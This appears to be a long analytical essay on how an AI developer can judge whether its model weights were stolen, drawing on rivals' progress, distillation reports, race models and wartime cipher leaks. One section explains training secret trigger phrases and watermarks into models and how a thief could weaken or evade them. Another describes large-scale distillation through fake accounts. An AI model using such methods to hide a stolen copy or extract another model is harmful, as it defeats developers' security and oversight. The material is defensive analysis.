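A developer can also estimate $d$ by hiring a team to try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights, without warning its security staff, and counting how often the staff notice. If they notice 15 attempts out of 20, $d$ is perhaps 0.75 against attackers of that skill. A state would use more skilled and patient attackers, so 0.75 is an upper limit on $d$ against a state. That is still more useful for a decision than a guess, and the developer can get it without learning anything about foreign intelligence services.

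### A rival's sudden progress

If a developer can't find traces of a thief, it could look for the results of a theft. A rival that had been six months behind and suddenly caught up would look suspicious.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (in Russian) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only the American flagships, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that K3 also beat those two at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though Moonshot concedes that K3 is behind them overall.

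Within about a week, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that he said the government had such evidence, and that China rejected similar claims. American officials called the alleged distillation stealing, but nobody was accusing Moonshot of copying the weights.

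A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That's a fair point against the idea that K3 learned mainly from Fable, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, or training on answers from older Claude models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. It also described how another Chinese company, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which shows that at least the collection of answers can start very quickly.

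Some users noticed that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt published a statistical analysis that found this in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. A model trained on Claude's answers might well pick up the habit, even from answers that other people had posted online. But in September, Anthropic said it had found nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi users that Moonshot had secretly passed on to Claude through some of its 5,380 fake accounts (The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, also in Russian). If that was happening in July, some of the answers in which Kimi claimed to be Claude may have come from Claude. Running K3 from its published weights would settle this, because nobody could then reroute the requests.

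Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. The article also says K3 was almost certainly trained on restricted Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Those chips would explain some of the progress too. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. A company that found a way around such a shortage might improve suddenly without taking anything from an American developer.

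### How distillation changes the odds

Distillation was common enough in 2026 to be the ordinary explanation for fast progress. In its February report, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. By September Anthropic had found further attacks from seven Chinese laboratories. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini, and OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese firms were using networks of resellers to get around its controls, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The accusers want tighter controls on their competitors, so they have an interest in making these claims. China's commerce ministry says the allegations have no factual or legal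 basis.

A developer has little reason to suspect that its weights were stolen when a rival improves. To use invented figures, say the developer has put the probability of theft at 0.18 after a period of silence. If a rival with the weights would make a sudden leap 80% of the time, and a rival without them only 10% of the time, a leap should raise the estimate to 0.63. But if distillation, new chips and good research would produce a leap 60% of the time without the weights, the estimate rises only to 0.22. Each new legitimate or semi-legitimate way of catching up makes a leap weaker evidence of theft.

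A developer can do better than this by checking its own records. Distillation is much easier to detect than the use of a stolen copy, because a distiller has to keep sending questions to the developer's model. Anthropic used IP addresses and other details of requests to identify laboratories that were distilling its models, and it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Distillation would explain a rival's sudden improvement in coding if the rival had just sent millions of coding questions. Theft deserves a closer look when the improvement is in a skill that nobody seems to have distilled.

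One case from 2026 comes close to that description. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release, and Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil it. Theft of the weights could explain the match, but nothing public points to theft in particular. Zhipu could have distilled weaker models and improved on them, Anthropic could have missed some distillation, or Zhipu's researchers could just be good at this. AISI estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months in cyber tasks, so one would expect a match at about that time.

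A developer that watches rivals for signs of theft has to decide how large a jump in capability should count as a warning. With a low threshold, it will suspect theft whenever a Chinese lab releases a good model, and its government may respond to a crime that didn't happen. Raising the threshold means missing a thief who improves gradually. No threshold avoids both mistakes as long as honest rivals can improve quickly. A thief can also conceal what the stolen model can do. An intelligence service that ran one only inside its own laboratories, for example, would not appear on any leaderboard. The absence of a jump is therefore weak evidence that the weights are still secret.

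### Marks in the weights and secret phrases

A developer can prepare for a theft by making its model recognisable. It can train a secret phrase into the model, and it can also hide a mark, called a forensic watermark, in the weights.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where each copy of a model was in use. The developer writes this information as a 128-bit message and adds redundancy so that it can still read the message if a few bits are damaged. It then picks weights at random from one layer of the model and makes a tiny change to each. The changes are too small to stand out, but the developer knows which weights it altered and can recover the message by adding up the effect across them. If every server carries a different mark, the developer can tell which server a stolen copy came from, and so where to fix its security.

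The mark takes about a tenth of a second to compute on one chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits had flipped, and the redundancy was enough to recover the whole message. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a single layer, and Brown and colleagues didn't try to remove the mark on purpose, as a thief would. The thief in their compression experiment also retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in this test. Heavy compression would also disturb the small changes that carry the message.

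A secret phrase is easier to check because the developer only needs to query the suspect model. Suppose the developer trains its model to answer each of ten nonsense phrases with an assigned reply, chosen from two odd replies that other models would give equally often. An unrelated model would match all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so a false alarm is very unlikely. A missed theft is more of a worry, because the thief might weaken the response with further training or block strange inputs.

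Secret phrases have another advantage, which is that they can separate theft from distillation. K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from Claude's ordinary answers. It would have been very unlikely to learn the reply to a phrase that nobody outside Anthropic had ever typed. (A rival that distilled a stolen copy in private might escape this test, since its new model would have the abilities without the marks. The watermark wouldn't survive either, because the new model has entirely different weights.)

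Both methods require access to the suspect model. The developer can look for a watermark only if it has the weights, perhaps because the thief published them or a defector brought them out. It can try a phrase only if the thief offers the model to outsiders. Published weights like K3's are easy to check, but few thieves with a reason for secrecy would publish them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief would let outsiders use the model, and that a secret phrase would then expose it 95% of the time. The detection probability of the whole scheme is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. A developer that had put the probability of theft at 0.6, tried its phrases on every model it could find and got no response should lower its estimate only to

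$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.905}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.095} \approx 0.58.$$

Improving the phrase from 95% to 100% would hardly change that. The developer would learn much more from a spy, an informer or a seized server, which could reveal what a rival runs in private.

### What a test of theft is worth

The three-plan example shows how much a better test would be worth to a developer, in the same invented units. If the probability of theft is 0.6, the expected loss is 40 for spending the lead, 43 for racing and 38 for hedging, so a developer without a test would hedge.

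Suppose instead that a perfect test could settle the question before the developer chose. It would spend the lead if the weights were secret, losing 10, and race if they weren't, losing 45. Its expected loss would be

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 45 = 31.$$

The test is therefore worth 7 units, which is the most the developer should spend on it. All of its value comes from letting the developer avoid a plan it would have regretted, since the test can't undo a theft.

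A perfect test is worth the most, 7.5, when the probability of theft is 0.5. At 0.2 it is worth only 3, because the developer would spend the lead anyway and would usually be right. At 0.95 it is worth 1.5. A developer should therefore put the most effort into gathering evidence when it is least sure which plan to choose, and should expect to gain little from it when already convinced.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the developer races whenever a test finds a theft. If the test never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of thefts, its value at a 0.6 probability of theft falls from 7 to 5.2. If it misses half, its value falls to 2.5. The secret phrases above, which miss about 90%, are worth less than 0.3. False alarms do slightly more damage. A test that catches every theft but wrongly flags a fifth of innocent rivals is worth 4.6, because the developer then races needlessly 8% of the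 time, which is the worst mistake in the table.

| Thefts missed | False alarms when nobody took the weights | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.0 |
| 20% | None | 5.2 |
| None | 20% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.4 |

The last row uses the error rates from the earlier example about sudden progress, in which 80% of thieves and 60% of honest rivals leap ahead. Watching a rival's benchmark scores would catch most thieves, but by this measure it is almost worthless for deciding whether to pause. In the last two rows, the test is so unreliable that even after an alarm the developer should still hedge, as it would without the test, rather than race. The test helps in these rows only because an all-clear makes it reasonable to spend the lead.

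These values cover only the decision about pacing. The same test would also help a developer decide how closely to guard the weights and how much to prepare for misuse. With the invented losses given earlier for those decisions, a perfect test at 0.6 would be worth another 6 units for guarding and 2 for misuse, which brings the total to 15 if the three decisions don't affect one another. If racing after a theft leads to a loss of 70 instead of 45, the developer would never race, and a perfect test would be worth 4 units for pacing instead of 7.

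The developer also needs the answer before the pause ends, so a two-week log search may be worth paying for even when a more accurate five-month search isn't.

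## Whether believing a rival has caught up makes a developer less careful

A developer that can't find out in time whether a rival has its weights must act on what it believes. A false belief that the weights were stolen is very harmful only if managers who think a rival has caught up respond by cutting safety work.

### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that believing a rival has caught up makes a developer less careful. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability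 that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

Another difference from a single cautious developer is that the teams mind losing to one another. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, $e$. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and $1-e$ if another team wins safely. A team doesn't care who wins if $e$ is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

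When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on $\Delta$, the gap in capability between it and the second team:

$$s = \begin{cases} \Delta/e & \text{if } \Delta < e \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta \geq e. \end{cases}$$

The formula follows from what the second team can gain by overtaking. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the second team has to cut its own safety below $s - \Delta$ to win, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team therefore gives up when

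$$s - \Delta \leq (1-e)s,$$

which is the same as $s \leq \Delta/e$. This is as careful as the leader can be without losing the race.

Suppose, using invented figures, that full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, so that a month's lead is worth 0.1 on the capability scale, and that enmity is 0.8. A developer with a six-month lead chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. With a one-month lead, it chooses 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. If the two developers are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Neither can reduce the risk by taking precautions alone, because the other would then win and cause the disaster.

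Anthropic's promise to delay works in a similar way, since it lapses when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

### When the developer is wrong about its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information the teams have is accurate. We can model a mistaken belief by assuming that the developer applies the formula to the lead it thinks it has, while the rival knows the true gap, as a thief would.

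| Actual lead | Lead the developer believes it has | Developer's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.75 | Developer | 25% |
| 6 months | 1 month (false theft) | 0.125 | Developer | 87.5% |
| 1 month | 6 months (false secrecy) | 0.75 | Rival | 35% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.125 | Developer | 87.5% |

In the second row, the developer gives up most of its precautions and gains nothing, because it would still have won if it had kept them, even against a rival that took none.

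In the third row, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the rival overtakes it with a level just under 0.65. The developer loses the race, but the chance of disaster is, surprisingly, much lower than if it had known the truth. A developer that knew would cut its precautions a little to get back in front, the rival would respond by cutting its own, and they would continue down to 0.125, where the rival gives up.

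The mistake hardly hurts the developer by its own standards. The rival's 65% chance of success is worth 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 to the developer, compared with 0.125 from winning the more dangerous race. But this depends on how much the developer minds losing. If enmity were 1, a rival's success would be worth nothing to the developer, and false secrecy would deprive it of the 0.1 it could have had by winning.

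The third row also assumes that the rival fears a disaster as much as the developer does and takes every precaution it can. A thief that cared less might win with a safety level of 0.1, which would make the chance of disaster 90%. The model is therefore better evidence that wrongly assuming theft is dangerous than that wrongly assuming secrecy is harmless.

### Whether knowing more about rivals is dangerous

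Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether teams would be safer if they knew less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 0% when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is fairly unlikely. If each team also knows its rival's capability, even a strong leader takes risks when the other team is close behind, and that happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing something.

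The result doesn't hold for all parameter values in the model. If enmity and $\mu$ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when the two teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they also know each other's. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, but a developer can't avoid knowing how good its own AI is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public knowledge lowers the risk in many more cases. They change the rule for who wins. If $k$ is a competitor's capability minus its safety level, then competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ with probability

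$$\frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}.$$

They call $m$ decisiveness. When $m$ is low, luck matters a great deal and a weaker competitor often wins. A competitor that is 0.1 ahead after precautions has a 56% chance of winning if $m$ is 2.5, 62% if it is 5, and 99% if it is 50. When $m$ is infinite, the stronger competitor always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

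Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart, but they cut precautions to get ahead when they learn they are close. If a tiny advantage decides the race, the second effect is very large, and secrecy can be safer. If luck matters more, close competitors gain less from cutting corners, so the first effect outweighs the second. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge became the safer condition once $m$ fell below about 6.

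The two teams of researchers therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about luck. Both teams also average over cases in which the rivals turn out to be close and cases in which they turn out to be far apart. A developer that believes a thief has its model already thinks it is in the close case, so the far-apart cases don't apply to it. In the close case, both teams' models predict fewer precautions unless luck matters enough.

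Putting the earlier example into Emery-Xu and colleagues' model shows how much luck matters to the leader's choice.

| How far luck decides the race | Safety level with a six-month lead | Safety level with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Somewhat ($m = 5$) | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| A great deal ($m = 2.5$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, a false belief in theft makes the developer less careful, but only about half as much as in the top row. In the bottom row it makes no difference. While rivals can copy much of a new model's ability through distillation, a one-month lead probably isn't decisive, and the lower rows may roughly apply. If AI systems begin to greatly speed up AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, and managers would have more reason to fear losing it. The top row would describe their behavior if they believed a small lead could grow this way,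 even if they were wrong.

In these models, precautions also always slow a developer down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the effect of performance on safety vary, and find that closing the gap between competitors makes them cut corners only when better performance makes safety considerably harder to achieve. If customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars, evenly matched competitors can stay careful. Customer pressure may protect tests for faults that customers would notice, but it gives much less protection to work on rare catastrophes or on models that a company uses only internally.

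### An experiment with 340 people

These models describe what rational competitors would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually behave. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company.

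In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, which gave an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players shared the prize.

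The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the higher its risk of a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen it in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The race was otherwise the same for every group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than people facing 60%. They found practically no difference between these groups (0.03 of a standard deviation). They added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the regression estimates and discussion support it.) A separate measure of each person's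 willingness to take risks didn't predict unsafe choices.

The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Among people who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen unsafe development. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step further behind raised a player's odds of switching by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

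The evidence about position is weaker than the title suggests. The estimate was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis ($p = 0.11$). Among people who had just chosen unsafe development, the relationship was, if anything, reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

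The effect of the opponent's behaviour is better supported, though it may be smaller than it looks. In an analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would also choose unsafely by only about 1.3, which could have been chance ($p = 0.057$). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from players in a pair being alike from the start.

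### From a visible rival to a hidden one

Players in this experiment could see both positions, both players' accumulated risk and the opponent's last move, so they never had to guess whether a rival had secretly caught up. The experiment can show how people respond to being behind, but not how strongly they respond to suspecting that a rival has drawn level.

People act on what they believe, so a manager who is certain of a theft may respond much as if the rival's position were visible. If so, the mild effect of position in the experiment is some evidence that wrongly believing a model was stolen makes developers less careful. But watching the opponent do something unsafe had a larger effect, and a developer cannot watch a thief who runs the stolen model in secret. A competitor's careless public release might therefore lower a developer's standards more than a rumour that its own weights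 are in a foreign laboratory.

Unsafe play in the experiment also endangered only the player who chose it, and only if that player won. A disaster from advanced AI could harm everyone. That might make a developer's staff more cautious, or it might persuade them that caution is useless if the rival isn't cautious too. A closer test would hide the opponent's position, tell some players there was a 30% chance the opponent had just caught up, and compare their choices with those of players who were told nothing.

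### When level developers stop

A developer that chooses its safety level once, at the start of a race, can't respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and no new risk arises once both have stopped.

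If the rival has already stopped, a firm should continue as long as further progress raises its profits at a higher rate than the rate at which disaster threatens. The rival's level matters because a firm that is far ahead has less left to gain. Suppose two firms divide a market, and a firm that is $L$ months ahead has a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-0.2L)}.$$

Its profits then grow at a monthly rate of 0.2 times the rival's share. (The 0.2 is invented, but Fudenberg and Koh's leading example divides a market in this way.) A firm six months ahead has 77% of the market, so its profits grow by about 5% a month if it continues. A firm level with its rival has 50%, so its profits grow by 10% a month.

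If the risk of disaster is 7% a month, the firm should stop when it is six months ahead of its rival and continue when the two are level. A developer that wrongly believed its rival had caught up by stealing its model would therefore continue when it should have stopped. Below 5%, the belief makes no difference because the firm continues in either case. Above 10%, the firm would rather stop in either case, but if its rival is still active, it also needs the rival to stop.

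In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms that see each other's decisions immediately don't need an agreement to stop, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will notice and stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. If each firm also suspects that the other would never stop whatever happened, and trust is low enough, disaster is the only outcome. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster news can make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

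By these standards, believing that a hidden thief has caught up could do more damage than believing that a known competitor has. A developer that presumes a secret theft thinks its rival is level, can't see whether the rival has stopped, and has little reason to trust it. Even a thief that wanted to stop would have trouble saying so, because it would first have to admit having the model. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes might let American companies watch one another, but they wouldn't get into a foreign laboratory that was hiding a stolen model.

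### When level developers pause together

A firm has less to fear from pausing if it can resume work later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets firms resume and adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than racing firms can advance. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

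Suppose a month of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 6%, a month of its rival's progress lowers them by 4%, and safety research advances at half of full racing speed. (These figures are invented.) If both race, their profits grow at 2% a month. If both advance only as fast as safety research, they grow at 1%. Both therefore do better by going slowly if racing from the threshold exposes them to an average risk of disaster above 1% a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, the condition for this is

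$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \geq (1-g)(\alpha - \beta),$$

where $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is that average risk (strictly, the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable), $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of racing speed, $\alpha$ is the gain from a firm's own progress and $\beta$ is the loss from its rival's. With these figures the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.01.

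A firm that races while the other goes slowly gains more than 1%, though, so it may take a higher risk to deter both from racing. The model therefore has three ranges of risk. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to the current position and not to past behaviour. At low risk, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk, holding back is the only equilibrium.

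In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader goes some way above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level both pause, unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case both race. A developer that believed a rival had its model would think the two were level, so it might pause if safety research was close behind and race if it was far behind.

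This joint pause requires each firm to see how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh find that the pause is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A stolen model that the thief never releases would remain hidden indefinitely. The case for a pause between equally advanced developers is therefore stronger when the rival's progress is public than when the developer only suspects a theft.

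### When catching up removes the prize

Some people would expect a developer that believes its model was stolen to become more careful. On this argument, developers cut corners to win something, and there may be nothing worth winning if a rival can copy whatever they build. Managers who believe they have lost their lead would therefore have one less reason to take risks.

The leader's safety is $\Delta/e$, so a belief in theft lowers safety by reducing $\Delta$, but may also raise it by reducing $e$. In the earlier example, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1. To keep the developer's safety level at 0.75, enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.13. This argument therefore requires the prize for winning to shrink in about the same proportion as the lead.

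Shrinking the prize can make a developer more careful in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If each developer promised 90% of those profits to causes it minded supporting only a little (0.2 on the enmity scale), the effective enmity in the example would fall from 0.8 to about 0.10. A developer with a lead of only one month would then choose full safety. But such a promise doesn't change the lead, while a theft removes it and may leave most of the prize.

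Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask the same question about countries that could build AI far more capable than people. A country scores 1 for winning safely, $1-W$ if its rival wins safely, and $-C$ in a catastrophe. Racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. They find that a race is the usual outcome when countries are nearly level, but that a pause becomes rational if a catastrophe is costly enough or the advantage to the winner, $W$, is small enough. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing such systems.)

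A simplified version gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose two countries are level, and one that races while the other pauses always wins. If the rival pauses, pausing too gives an even chance of winning safely, which is worth $1 - W/2$. Racing alone is worth $0.85 - 0.15C$. Pausing is therefore better when

$$1 - \frac{W}{2} > 0.85 - 0.15C.$$

If the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing only if a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. The threshold falls to 1.3 if $W$ is 0.7, and if $W$ is 0.3, a catastrophe of any severity is enough. But if the rival races, racing is better than pausing at any of these values, because the country that pauses loses for certain and faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' full model, where the outcome is uncertain, the risk of a very severe catastrophe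 can justify a pause even against a rival that races.

A smaller gap may also calm the country that was behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the team found a larger gap meant more risk when rivals were very hostile, so in that case catching up could make everyone safer. This applies only if the theft is real, because a developer's mistaken belief that its rival has caught up would not calm a rival that knew it was still behind.

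The effect on the developer also depends on whether it thinks the thief still has access. If managers expect the thief to take each new model too, they have little reason to race, as in the earlier example, where racing after a theft loses 70. A false belief in theft would do more harm if managers thought the thief had copied only one model, because they may then race to pull ahead with the next.

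## What wrong beliefs about secrecy have cost in the past

Nobody has documented an AI developer being wrong about whether a rival had its weights. But armed forces and intelligence agencies have believed their secrets were safe when they weren't, and have also suspected leaks that never happened. Enough of their files are now public to show how they made these mistakes.

### The German navy and Enigma

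In the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with an enormous number of possible settings, which operators changed frequently. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain built on earlier Polish work and began reading the German navy's messages in 1941. The Allies used these messages to steer convoys away from German submarines. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, German intelligence bureaus investigated several times during the war and kept concluding that the enemy could not regularly read Enigma.

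The Germans had an early warning that Enigma was insecure. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret NSA history. Polish prisoners confirmed that their side had broken Enigma, but the ones who talked didn't know how. German experts worked out that one attack was possible with a special machine or a very long run of punch-card work. They doubted that the Poles had managed either, but the Poles had built such machines. The Germans fixed the weakness they had found, added more plugs to Enigma's plugboard and stopped worrying.

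More clues had appeared by 1943. The navy reviewed the places where its U-boats had met other vessels at sea and found that, for a period in August, Allied forces had turned up at every one. That same month, the agent whom German military intelligence considered its best in Washington reported that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders. The naval command left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason.

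These explanations were reasonable, since Allied aircraft did find U-boats by radar and shore stations did locate them from their radio signals. The naval staff also came to think that radiation from the U-boats' own radar warning receivers had revealed their positions. Each explanation made a lost U-boat weaker evidence that Enigma had been broken, just as distillation makes a rival's sudden progress weaker evidence of stolen weights.

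The Allies worked to keep the false explanations believable. Commanders could act on a decrypted message only if they had a second source that could account for what they knew, such as a prisoner's statement or a fix on a radio signal. Reports often credited the information to an invented secret agent called Boniface. The rule wasn't followed perfectly, and Meyer thinks the attacks at the meeting points were where it slipped. But it worked well enough that U-boat radio traffic filled up with attempts to explain the success of Allied location devices, as OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* describes. (OP-20-G was the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, and it was reading these attempts as they went out.)

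The way the Germans organised their inquiries also protected the belief. Smith (1997) points out in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that the service investigating the navy's suspicions was also responsible for the navy's ciphers, so it was judging its own work. Evidence stayed in separate offices. Meyer finds that the naval command apparently never learned of the Polish decrypts, and that the armed forces' high command never saw the report from Washington, because Hitler had ordered in 1940 that secrets go only to those who needed them. In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff finds that the surviving files of the navy's inquiries show flawed methods and a refusal to take fairly obvious signs seriously. This may not be true of every service. The German codebreaking departments disagreed about Enigma, and Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog on wartime codebreaking, cautions that historians have yet to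 study all the relevant files in detail.

The Germans also took more precautions than their trust in Enigma would suggest. In February 1942 the navy gave its U-boats a version with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages until December. After the Allies sank two vessels at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean in March 1944, the navy introduced special settings for each U-boat. It took these measures because it suspected that somebody was capturing or betraying the keys. They made the codebreakers' work much harder, but the navy kept using Enigma.

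By February 1943 a manufacturer had tooled up to produce an improved rotor that would have strengthened Enigma, but officials put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure. In 1944 a young lieutenant, Frowein, spent a few months studying Enigma and showed that an enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key, work for which he received a decoration. The factory had nearly finished an order for 12,000 of the new rotors when the war ended.

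In 1970, 25 years after Germany's defeat, Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, still wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He reasoned partly that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, but they did keep quiet about it until 1974.

The Allies made the same mistake about one of their own convoy ciphers, but corrected it much sooner. According to the timeline in *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, they first feared that the Germans were reading it in February 1943, confirmed this in May, and then acted. German headquarters had radioed information from decrypted Allied messages to its U-boats without disguising the source well enough, and OP-20-G admits that it might otherwise never have proved the leak. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* reports that the Allies also set up teams to attack their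 own ciphers and look for flaws. The German navy had nothing as effective until Frowein.

### The Walker ring

The US Navy later wrongly trusted its ciphers for about 17 years. John Walker, a naval communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell secrets, according to Station HYPO, a website on naval codebreaking. He sold cipher material until he retired from the navy in 1976. Jerry Whitworth, a friend he had recruited, probably kept supplying it until 1984. With the right keys, Soviet listeners could read American messages without breaking the cipher.

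Smith, a US Navy captain, lists the signs that something was wrong. Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing where and when they could watch American exercises and weapons tests. Soviet ships and submarines improved much faster than American analysts had predicted. From the early 1970s, Rich Haver, an experienced naval intelligence analyst, noticed that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have. He privately wondered about the navy's communications but had no proof. Investigators usually attributed leaks to careless talk or to patterns that a clever observer could have pieced together.

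The NSA, which was responsible for the ciphers, believed they would withstand codebreaking, and Smith thinks it was probably right. The navy was confident in its security for that reason. But its security also depended on its rules for handling keys and vetting staff, and the Soviets were reading its messages because those rules had failed.

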